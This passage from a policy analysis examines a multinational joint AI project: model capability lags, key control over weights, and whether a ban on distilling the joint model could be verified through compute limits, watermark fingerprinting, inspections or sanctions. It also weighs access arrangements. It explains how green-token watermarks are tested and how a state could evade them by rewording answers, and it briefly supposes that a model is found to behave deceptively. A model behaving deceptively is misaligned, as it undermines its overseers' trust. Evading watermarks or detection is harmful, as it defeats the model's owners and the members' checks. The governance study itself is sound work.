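The rest of the difference arises because models improve in steps. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Converting points to months also assumes steady progress, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and leading companies don't always release their best models, so those models don't appear in the index.

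All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were as good as a follower's current model. The project's members would care more about how long a new ability will stay exclusive. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. For the second estimate, scaling01 extended recent trends to see when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Mythos Preview has no official score on Epoch AI's index, so scaling01 assumed 161.

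| What the figure measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's usual rule | 4 |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's stricter rule | 6 |
| Open-weight models, 8 points at 15 points a year | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3, looking back, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, looking back, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Moonshot, from Mythos Preview's launch to a model that matches it | 8.6 |
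| Z.ai, from Mythos Preview's launch to a model that matches it | 8.8 |
| Chinese models as a group, from Mythos Preview's launch to a match | 11 |

The first index that scaling01 used for K3, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and fairly short programming problems. K3 appears close to the American models on this index because it is strong at programming. It did much worse on difficult mathematics, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A member that mainly wanted help with programming could therefore be closer to the joint project than an overall score suggested.

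These lags combine the effects of chips, engineers, published research and copied answers, and no comparable group of followers did without the answers, so the effect of distillation can't be isolated. Open models were four months behind while some of their developers were already distilling, and nobody knows how far behind they would have been otherwise. scaling01 noticed that leading Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than those of American developers since about autumn 2025. Distillation might explain this, but so might the ease of following a known path, training aimed at well-known tests, or luck.

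A member's lag could be quite different. Lawful access would shorten it, but most members have fewer chips and less experience than Alibaba or Moonshot, and the joint model might be further ahead of the open models they would start from.

### What a few months are worth

If a member trails by about six months, people can reasonably disagree about whether key control has achieved much. One view is that the member will get the same capability anyway, only later. The other is that a delay of months is valuable when AI is improving fast, and that the holder of the weights also has more chips and every new version.

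Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If a member's lag in months were the same on this measure, a copy four months behind could handle tasks half as long as those the project's model could handle. At 6.4 months the tasks would be a third as long, and at 8.6 months less than a quarter. The same number of months could also come to represent more progress. If AI tripled the speed of research, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as 18 months do now. The speedup may be much smaller, since other parts of the work become bottlenecks. At Anthropic, for example, people had trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude wrote it.

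CNAS argues that each American model Chinese developers distill locks in gains for them just as AI may be starting to speed up its own development. On this view, a developer that copies a model early enough can use the copy to build its next model and reduce its lag. But the leader can do the same with a better model and more chips. Neither CNAS nor Epoch AI has the data to settle which effect is larger.

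The answer matters most if the United States seizes the project's data centers, which is the danger MacAskill's split keys are meant to guard against. Locked weights would keep it from using the exact model, so it would have to rely on a copy trained earlier. The project's staff and the other members' data centers might continue without it. If AI were improving very fast, a copy several months old could be a serious handicap. But the United States would have the chips to run its copy on a huge scale and keep improving it, so its lag would probably be shorter than any other member's. The keys would protect the other members best if those members also kept enough chips to stay ahead.

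Key control does much less to keep a dangerous skill from spreading. If models above a certain level can help design a biological weapon, a copy that reaches that level eight months late is just as dangerous from then on. The delay is still useful if people use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between a leader's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to others, when the leader can share warnings and build defenses. They add that defenders may be unable to keep up in some fields, particularly biology. In cybersecurity, eight months might be enough to fix the worst flaws a new model finds, if those responsible for the software act quickly.

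The members might also want to be able to pause. Suppose the project finds that its model behaves deceptively and stops training for a year while it looks for the cause. A member that trailed by eight months and kept training on its own could pass the project before the year was over. Anthropic warns that a company that continues while others pause could take the lead in the same way. The members could use their keys to keep the project's weights locked during the pause, but the keys would have no effect on a copy.

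If exclusive updates are as valuable as the defenders of key control believe, they also create a problem for the smaller members, which would join partly to avoid being cut off. A copy would be good enough for work such as translation or processing benefits claims, where an older model is nearly as good. But it would protect them poorly against an opponent with the current version, so they would still depend for their defense on whoever controlled access to the joint model. Under MacAskill's voting rules, that would usually be the United States.

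## Could a ban on distillation be verified and enforced between states?

The members could also agree not to train their own models on the joint model's answers. They would have to write this rule into Forethought's draft treaty at the start or add it later by amendment, which the United States could veto.

States would first have to decide what the ban forbids. American policy debates usually focus on how someone obtained a model's answers, as CNAS's definition does, so they don't help with a member state that has its own account. AI companies' terms of service are more useful. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission.

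A treaty could use similar words, but it would have to settle cases that a company can leave to its own judgment. For example, a ministry might use the joint model to clean up old tax records, then give them to a national laboratory to train on. The laboratory's programmers might also use the joint model to write their training software. US legislators haven't settled the definition either. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill of 22 October 2026 that would have NIST and industry work out what counts as a distillation attack. One person told Reuters that developers in China have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of training data.

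### Far below the compute limit

The Forethought draft caps national training at 10²⁷ operations. A member can exceed the cap only if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

Distillation uses far less computation than that. Suppose a member fine-tunes a model with a trillion weights on 6.4 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's fine-tuning set. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight and token, this takes

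6 × 10¹² × 6.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.8 × 10²² operations,

about 26,000 times less than the limit. With 400 billion tokens, Nathan Lambert's upper estimate for the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, still about 400 times less. The member would have to train on some 170 trillion tokens to need approval.

Pre-training a very large student from scratch might exceed the limit, but a member can download an open-weight model and only fine-tune it. Counting the downloaded model's training toward the limit would make little difference at present. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and adding 400 billion tokens of fine-tuning would still leave the total below 1 percent of the limit.

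Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt progress toward AI far smarter than people, propose much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The table applies both sets of limits to four fine-tuning runs, counting only the new operations. In the smallest run, DeepSeek trained a Qwen student on R1's text.

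| Student and training text | Operations | Times below Forethought's limit | Under Scher and colleagues' limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, 4 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million | No approval needed |
| 1 trillion weights, 6.4 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²² | 26,000 | Approval and monitoring |
| 1 trillion weights, 150 billion tokens | 9 × 10²³ | 1,100 | Approval and monitoring |
| 1 trillion weights, 400 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 420 | Banned |

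Even the strict limits would miss the smallest run, and the accompanying chip rules might miss it too. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each chip sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second, 16 of them would finish the run in about six days.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations is an imperfect measure. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and they warn that an invention that made fine-tuning much more effective would be a major risk to the agreement. They therefore propose restricting AI research as well, and allowing medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods. A joint project couldn't adopt these limits unchanged, because they would outlaw its own model. It could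 exempt itself and apply them to the members' laboratories, but the members would then give up most of their national AI programs to prevent one use of them, distillation.

### Marking the answers

If compute limits don't catch the training, the trained model might still contain evidence of it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) explains why this evidence is hard to find unless the teacher's owner has prepared for it. Most tests of whether a language model saw a particular text in pre-training do little better than chance. Models often fail to reproduce text they trained on, and they sometimes produce text they never saw.

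The owner can prepare by watermarking the teacher's answers. A common scheme uses a secret key and the last few tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list. The teacher then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token. In the earlier example of the tablet, suppose "food" is the only green token and δ is 1. The probability of "food" rises from 20 to 40 percent, and that of "water" falls from 70 to 52 percent. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader sees no pattern, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

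A student trained on watermarked text picks up a weaker version of the same preference, according to earlier research by Sander and colleagues that Xu and colleagues build on. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it n beginnings of texts and finds how often the next token is green. Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary and g the share of green tokens the model produces. If the model's choices have nothing to do with the key, g should be close to γ, and the chance of seeing an excess this large is at most

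p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model chooses green tokens 52 percent of the time. After 1,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.45, which is no evidence. It falls to about 0.0003 after 10,000 prompts and to one in a million after 17,300. At 51 percent, reaching one in a million would take about 69,000 prompts.

A strong watermark makes the teacher's answers worse, so Xu and colleagues looked for one that students learn more easily. Like antidistillation sampling, on which they built it, their method uses a small stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives a token probability q, and gives all the green tokens together probability L, the token's logit changes in proportion to

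Δ = q(1 − L) for a green token, and Δ = −qL for any other.

If the stand-in had the same probabilities as the teacher in the tablet example, Δ would be +0.16 for "food", −0.14 for "water" and −0.02 for "milk". The method mostly changes likely tokens, which a student is most likely to learn, and leaves rare ones almost unchanged.

In a test on school-level math problems, at equal teacher accuracy, p was 0.01 for the new method and 0.09 for the older watermark. The method also worked when its designers assumed nothing about the student's architecture. But a p of 0.01 means up to one in a hundred innocent models would look this suspicious, which is a weak basis for accusing a government. More prompts could strengthen the evidence. If the excess of green tokens stayed the same, doubling the prompts would square p, to 0.0001.

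Testing for either the trace-rewriting watermark or green tokens requires access to the suspect model, but not to its weights. The trace-rewriting test needs only about 20 queries, but somebody has to enter a secret trigger and read the model's reply. The green-token test requires the key and either the model's token probabilities or one sampled token per prompt.

### A model that outsiders can't query

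If a member uses its copy to run a public service, the project can test it by sending queries like anybody else. If only an intelligence agency uses the copy, the project can't test it and may not know that it exists. Members could promise to open all their national models to testing, but a member that broke the ban could hide the copy or show the inspectors a different model.

A member could also try to keep the watermark out of its student model. The green-token signal depends on the exact sequence of words, so having another model reword the answers would probably remove much of it. If the member used the joint model only as a grader, the student would train on almost none of the joint model's text and so would probably not learn the watermark. Both claims are inferences from how the scheme works, and a member that held both the answers and the student could test them in private.

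A positive result would not prove deliberate distillation either, because the test shows only that the model's word choices are related to the key. Governments would publish reports and websites written with the joint model's help, and any model pre-trained on the web would learn from them. DeepSeek's base model picked up many of OpenAI's answers in this way. The project could use a different key for each member, which would show whose answers a model had learned from and might expose members that pooled their answers. But a Japanese model that carried Japan's watermark might have learned it from the Japanese government's own web pages. A fine-tuning set should leave a stronger signal than scattered web pages, though the project would need experiments to measure how strong each signal is likely to be.

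The accused government would also demand to see the key, to check that nobody had rigged the test. Anyone who has the key can more easily remove the watermark or forge it in other text, which Xu and colleagues call spoofing. An independent panel could hold the keys instead. If the panel published a fingerprint of each key before the project used that key, it couldn't later try many keys and present the one that happened to incriminate a member.

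### Training records and chip hours

Inspectors could look for distillation at the laboratory doing it. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to large groups of chips, at least until tamper-resistant devices on the chips could take over some of the monitoring. Inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training a model or only running one. If the agreement allowed the training, they would check that the laboratory used approved methods.

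To verify a ban on distillation, inspectors would have to check training data as well as computation, because fine-tuning on the joint model's answers uses the same software and the same number of operations as fine-tuning on text written by people. A laboratory would have to record where every training file came from, and inspectors could compare the files with answers the project had stored. If the project's hardware kept members' conversations secret even from its own staff, the project could store only fingerprints of the answers. In either case, rewording the answers would defeat an exact comparison. Inspectors also couldn't detect copying by taking inventory, as nuclear inspectors do when they weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, because copying an answer doesn't remove the original.

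Inspectors would also need to check that the records were complete, which they could do by comparing the total operations recorded with what the laboratory's chips could have done. A national laboratory with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second, could perform 8.6 × 10²² operations a day. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 400 billion tokens would occupy the whole laboratory for 28 days, and inspectors should be able to see a gap that large. Fine-tuning it on 6.4 billion tokens would take less than 11 hours, or about 0.12 percent of the year's capacity, which breakdowns, failed runs and idle time would easily hide.

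Inspections would be intrusive even for members that complied. A defense laboratory may train models on classified documents, and inspectors from other countries would have to examine those documents to confirm their origin. Members that accepted the Forethought draft would already have agreed to oversight of their largest training runs. Checking for distillation would extend that oversight to small runs in ministries, universities and companies, because distillation can be done with a few chips.

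People may be a better source of evidence than machines. Scher and colleagues recommend interviewing researchers and setting up whistleblower programs, and argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. More people can fine-tune a downloaded model, so possible participants are harder to watch. A small team could do the work, and its members would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets. Still, one engineer who came forward with the training files could give the project direct proof, which the other methods do not provide.

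### Laws aimed at China

Governments designed existing measures against distillation for outsiders, so they offer little guidance on dealing with a member. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that distillation was not illegal. The US government has mainly responded with threats and proposals. On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CNAS, the memorandum previewed steps to help companies defend themselves, including by sharing government information with them, and to hold the foreign entities accountable. The Associated Press, in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026), noted that the administration's promise of a crackdown came as China was narrowing the gap in AI.

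Congress was considering a bill on AI model copying, H.R. 8283. Under a draft described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the government would identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctioning them, either through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, or under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) dates the vote to 22 April and estimates that carrying out the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031.

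H.R. 8283 had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four chip-control bills that lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defense bill, and H.R. 8283 isn't one of them. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it.

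The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would not protect a joint project if it passed. Its official title refers to "foreign adversaries" and to American-owned closed-source models, but Britain and Japan are allies, and under the Forethought draft the project itself would own the model. An American law on foreign adversaries also would not restrain the United States itself.

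The penalties have limits even against the companies they target. The Commerce Department does not treat answering API queries as an export it controls, CNAS explains, so putting a company on the Entity List may not stop American firms from serving it. For example, the department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for its part in China's military modernization, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu was querying Claude on a large scale about a year and a half later.

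Just Security recommends first adding the companies to the Entity List. If they don't stop, an emergency order could bar American cloud providers from supplying them with computing power for training, and penalize the executives and engineers responsible. The last step would be to freeze the companies' assets. The article warns that Chinese companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, and that China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Prosecution looks less promising, partly because the United States could not easily enforce an indictment against someone in China. It is also unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. The strongest criminal charge would be based on the use of fraudulent accounts, so it would not apply to a member querying under its own name.

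Diplomacy has not produced a shared rule on distillation. At the Chengdu talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitments. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The disagreement would matter to a joint project because the Forethought draft invites China to join as a non-founding member, and China could hardly accept a ban that treated distillation itself as theft.

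### Suspending a member

In one respect, a joint project could punish a member more easily than the United States can punish a Chinese company. The project runs the servers, so it can cut off a member's access in minutes without help from a court or a foreign government.

The difficulty is getting a decision to punish a violator. The Forethought draft says a non-member in bad standing would lose its API access and all trade related to AI, among other things, but a non-member could distill the project's model with fewer than 10²⁷ operations and keep its good standing. The draft's only way to punish members is a two-thirds vote, which the United States could block. Even a small founder would have some protection. Suppose the eight smaller founders had equal shares of their combined 15 percent, and countries held all the remaining equity. If one of the eight were accused and voted against its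 own punishment, the United States and the other seven would have about 65.1 percent of the votes, just short of two thirds, so they would need support from countries outside the founding group.

The members could avoid such a vote by agreeing in advance on an automatic penalty. For example, a technical panel might cut a member's quota whenever a fingerprint test reached one in a million and the member refused to open its training records. The United States would have to accept this before anyone was under suspicion, and the panel would need the power to act against the project's largest shareholder.

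A founding country could also retaliate in ways that an outside company can't. Its leaders would have access to the kill switches for the project's data centers, some of which might be on its territory. It would keep its piece of the key until the project encrypted the weights under a new key. The Netherlands could withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips, which MacAskill lists as a way smaller countries could put pressure on the United States. Suspending the United States would be even harder, because half of the data centers would be on American soil.

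Suspension would also leave the member with any copy it had already made. The project could demand that the member delete its copy before regaining access, but nobody could confirm that no others remained. A suspended member might also leave the project and stop accepting limits on its training. The threat of losing access would therefore deter a member most before it had a useful copy, but most of the evidence against it would appear only after the copy was in use.

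## How could members get the benefits without a supply of training data?

Since a ban would be hard to enforce, the joint project might do better to share its model's benefits in forms that release less text to train on. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information and a tool. People can copy its weights, but a developer can also let them use certain abilities without giving them the weights. Structured access means controlling how people use the tool and withholding what they would need to rebuild it.

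Shevlane describes training on a model's outputs as one way to steal the model, and suggests query quotas to limit this. The project could also change what it delivers.

### Five arrangements

The last column of the table is partly inferred from the voting rules in Forethought's draft treaty, which give the United States a simple majority by itself.

| Arrangement | What a member gains | Trainable output that leaves | Who must consent |
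|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed body in each member state holds the weights | Fast local service and a model it can adapt | As much as the body's chips can generate, with token probabilities | Two thirds of the votes to release the weights, and six of nine founders to decrypt them |
| Members query the model directly | Help with any task the model will do | Every answer, up to the quota | Two thirds of the votes to deploy; the United States could then set the terms |
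| Members use finished applications | Help with a fixed list of tasks | From one-word verdicts to whole documents | The same as for direct queries |
| Joint staff do work on request | Checked reports, designs or software | Only the finished work | A simple majority for the rules, then staff for each request |
| Members share the revenue | Money | None | Set in the treaty; two thirds of the votes to change it |

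Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would build frontier models together. He argues that central query access would be more secure, but that sending the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country would shorten response times and let that body fine-tune the model for local uses. An international agency would monitor the licensed bodies for copying of the model and for fine-tuning that gave it dangerous capabilities. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to nuclear power stations under inspection.

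Unlike a power station's fuel, the weights would not be used up, so a licensed body could run them indefinitely. It would also need them in usable form all day, so its government could order it to hand them over. With nine such bodies, the rule that six founders must agree to decryption would protect very little after the first delivery. Contracts would not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly put to military uses that their license prohibited. Sealed hardware could keep the weights from the licensed body's own staff, but the body would then have little more than a query interface to nearby servers.

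Finished applications supply less training data when their answers are short. Shevlane describes how developers built narrow tools on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One tool inserted each question into a template whose examples showed the model answering mathematics questions and declining one about politics. OpenAI could watch the prompts for signs that a developer had made the tool more general than promised.

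Suppose the joint project offers a tool that checks benefits claims and returns "approve" or "refer" with one of 200 reasons. Each result contains at most log₂(400) ≈ 8.6 bits, so ten million claims would produce about 11 megabytes of results. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set, estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, would fill about 26 gigabytes at four characters per token. A member could still use the ten million labeled claims to train its own model to check claims, but it would copy only that skill and learn little about the original model's others. Tools that write code or draft legal opinions would give no such protection. A fixed list of applications also can't help with problems nobody foresaw when the members agreed on it.

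Joint staff could handle unforeseen problems by querying the model themselves and sending back the result. DeepMind did something similar when it gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions for proteins of the COVID-19 virus before building them an interface. If 500 staff each finished four 5,000-token reports a day, nine founders would together receive 10 million tokens daily. With an equal share, one founder would need about 16 years to collect 6.4 billion tokens, but it could still gather a small set of excellent worked solutions within days.

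The main drawback is that employees from eight other countries could read a member's requests. The arrangement is therefore better suited to requests that reveal less about the member, such as checks of the model itself. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could upload an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. A member could use this method to look for hidden loyalties in the model without seeing the weights or collecting many answers.

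Members could receive a share of the revenue, which gives a distiller nothing to train on. Under the Forethought draft, if the project made a profit of $100 billion, the United States would receive $52 billion and the other eight founders $15 billion between them. Five percent would be split equally among all countries in good standing, or about $26 million each if 193 countries qualified. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing benefits could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. But money doesn't let countries shape the technology or avoid depending on foreign systems, which some of them want to do, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

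The project could mix these arrangements, for example by offering narrow applications to every ministry, direct queries to a few agencies, and work on request for the hardest problems. It would need a body to decide who gets which kind of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run such tiers. In a joint project, a body answerable to the members would fill that role instead of the company that builds the model.

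### Votes on use

Shevlane points out that wide access to a technology gives each user the freedom to use it but no power over how others use it. Licensed bodies holding the weights would have this kind of freedom. Members that wanted power over one another's use would have to require collective consent for using the running model as well as for decrypting the weights.

Members could use the same six-of-nine rule to control access to the model. The servers would run only under settings that six founders had signed, covering who may query the model, how much, and which version. MacAskill's plan doesn't include this arrangement, which would depend on sealed hardware that nobody has yet shown to work for this purpose. Whoever operated ordinary servers could ignore the settings.

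The rule for renewing or revoking the settings would determine whether the service continued when the founders disagreed. If the settings expired every three months unless six founders renewed them, any four could shut down the service. If the settings stayed in force until six founders revoked them, any four could keep the service running, even for a member that the other five suspected of distillation. A member that feared losing access would want the second rule.

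Votes on quotas would be the most frequent and intrusive. A government would have to ask foreign governments how much of its civil service's work could run on the model, and probably tell them why it needed more. A government also couldn't wait for a vote during a cyberattack. The members could reduce both problems by agreeing on a formula once a year and setting aside an emergency reserve that a member could use immediately and account for later.

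Delays in voting on new kinds of access would matter less, because few members would urgently need token probabilities, visible reasoning or a fine-tuning service. These features are also among those that would help a distiller most, so a slow review would be justified. But members would lose some sovereignty. If New Zealand wanted to fine-tune the model on Māori legal texts, it would need permission from countries with no stake in the matter. In Shevlane's version of a fine-tuning service, the developer vets each proposed change and makes it for the member, so New Zealand would also have to hand over the texts.

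The members could also vote to hold back the strongest version for a time. The US government imposed a selective release in June 2026, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, as reported in The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). For a distiller, the delay adds to the time that copying takes:

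copy's lag = delay before release + time needed to match the released version.

If the project held each version back for six months and a member then needed eight months to match it, the member's copy would be 14 months behind. But honest users would also be six months behind. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, their version could complete tasks only about a third as long as the newest one could. The delay would matter most to people defending computer systems, so joint staff might use the newest version on their behalf.

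A delay would also have to apply to everyone. Belfield models an allied partnership on the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which partner countries belonged to tiers that determined the order in which they got access, with the United States first. A joint project that copied this rule would give its newest model first to the member best equipped to distill it.

Intelsat, the satellite organization on which MacAskill based his plan, had a rule to limit deadlock. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that under the 1964 agreements, 14 important kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the European members couldn't block these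 decisions forever.

If task length doubles every four months, a joint project that waited sixty days to release a model would fall behind a rival by a factor of about 1.4. Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously in practice, and a joint project's members might too. But Belfield thinks formal votes risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects that the United States would make the decisions and consult its allies, whose main protection would be their ability to leave. The allies would then have no vote on anyone's quota.

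### Satellites and centrifuges

Intelsat gave its members free access to all of its inventions and technical data, along with satellite service and a return on their capital. This access was one of the main attractions for the Europeans, who had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. By the 1980s Intelsat faced competition from regional systems, including Europe's Eutelsat. European governments had also paid for their own satellite research, so it's hard to say how much the shared data contributed to Eutelsat.

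The agreements needed a separate promise of technical data because a country could relay telephone calls through a satellite for decades without learning how to build one. MacAskill left this promise out of his draft treaty, but members that used the joint model would still get some of its know-how through its answers.

Uranium enrichment is an example of the opposite policy. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that can make either reactor fuel or material for bombs. The *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (UK Government, 2007), a treaty the three countries signed with France in 2005, placed centrifuge development and manufacture in a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of ETC and bought its centrifuges, while competing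 with each other to sell enrichment.

The treaty allows a plentiful supply of centrifuges while keeping their design secret. Urenco and Areva may have as many centrifuges as they certify they need, but owning shares in ETC gives them no right to its classified information. The four governments must vote unanimously before the technology can be transferred outside their countries. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the plants as, in principle, "black boxes" to the companies that run them. ETC has made a few exceptions, sharing limited design information with safety regulators and with people who build centrifuges for the plants.

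The uranium a centrifuge produces reveals nothing about the centrifuge's design, so ETC can supply its customers without limit. The joint project can't do the same with a general-purpose model, because recipients could use its answers to train their own models. The comparison works best for narrow applications, which, like centrifuges, do one job and reveal little else. Centrifuge secrets still leaked through people. In the 1970s, long before ETC existed, A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge know-how that later served secret nuclear programs in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. The theft seems to have made the Dutch cautious, and their parliament debated the 2005 treaty for two years while Germany and Britain ratified it quickly.

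Another clause in the treaty might be easier to borrow. Each of the four governments may support centrifuge research for commercial use outside ETC only after ETC has declined the project. Members of a joint AI project could likewise agree to offer the joint project any plan for a national model first. They would then learn about each other's plans without proving where any training data came from, though a model built secretly for an intelligence agency would stay hidden.

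### Would a satisfied member still make a copy?

A government might want a copy as insurance against losing access, and the events of June 2026 gave many governments reason to worry. Sevenard and Cook (2026) write in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that an American order that month covered even foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. The company responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

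Confidence did not fully recover afterward. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, says that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* describes Mythos 5 as still limited to selected partners on strict terms. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it benefits if governments think this way, but that July the European Commission also described access to frontier models as a question of sovereignty.

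Friendly governments had also been treated unequally before the cut-off. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier Mythos model by April. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. These governments were customers or would-be customers of a foreign company. Members of a joint project would have treaty rights and votes, which should make them less anxious, but nobody has tested this.

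A simple comparison shows how much assured access might change. Let p be the chance that a member loses access, and V what a copy would then be worth to it. Let U be the value of anything else it could do with a copy, C the cost of making one, q the chance of getting caught and S the loss from being punished. Distilling pays if

pV + U > C + qS.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is $5 billion, C is $50 million and U is zero. A member that sees a 10 percent chance of losing access values the insurance at $500 million, ten times what it costs. At 1 percent, the insurance is worth $50 million and the member breaks even. Because copies are cheap, access has to be very dependable before the insurance stops being worthwhile. Adding a 5 percent chance of a $2 billion punishment raises the expected cost to $150 million, which would deter a member that sees a 1 percent chance of losing access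 but not one that sees a 10 percent chance.

The punishment is mostly the loss of access, though, so a permanent guarantee of access would leave little to punish with. The members would need a guarantee with one exception, such as when an independent panel finds that a member has distilled the model. The guarantee would also have to hold in practice. Having half the data centers outside the United States would help, but MacAskill's kill switches might let the leaders of any one founding country end the service for everybody. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones, and a member would judge the guarantee partly by whether that had happened.

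The project could also lower V by supplying the insurance itself. For example, a licensed body in each member state could hold a sealed copy of year-old weights, to use only if the service failed. A member entitled to this would have less reason to spend money on an imitation. But the members would have to accept more copies of the weights in more places, and a government that seized the copy in its country could remove the safety limits.

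Assured access does not reduce U. A member might want its own copy to keep its questions secret, to build a domestic AI industry, or to do things the other members had voted to forbid. If these uses were worth $200 million to it, distilling would pay in the example even with no risk of losing access. Such members could start from open-weight models instead, but the supply of good ones may shrink. Business Standard reports that Chinese officials have discussed export bans on their country's best models.

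The United States has the least reason to fear a cut-off. If it made a copy, it would probably do so to escape the two-thirds votes on how the model behaves and when to deploy it. Smaller members have more reason to fear one, so assured access should influence them much more.
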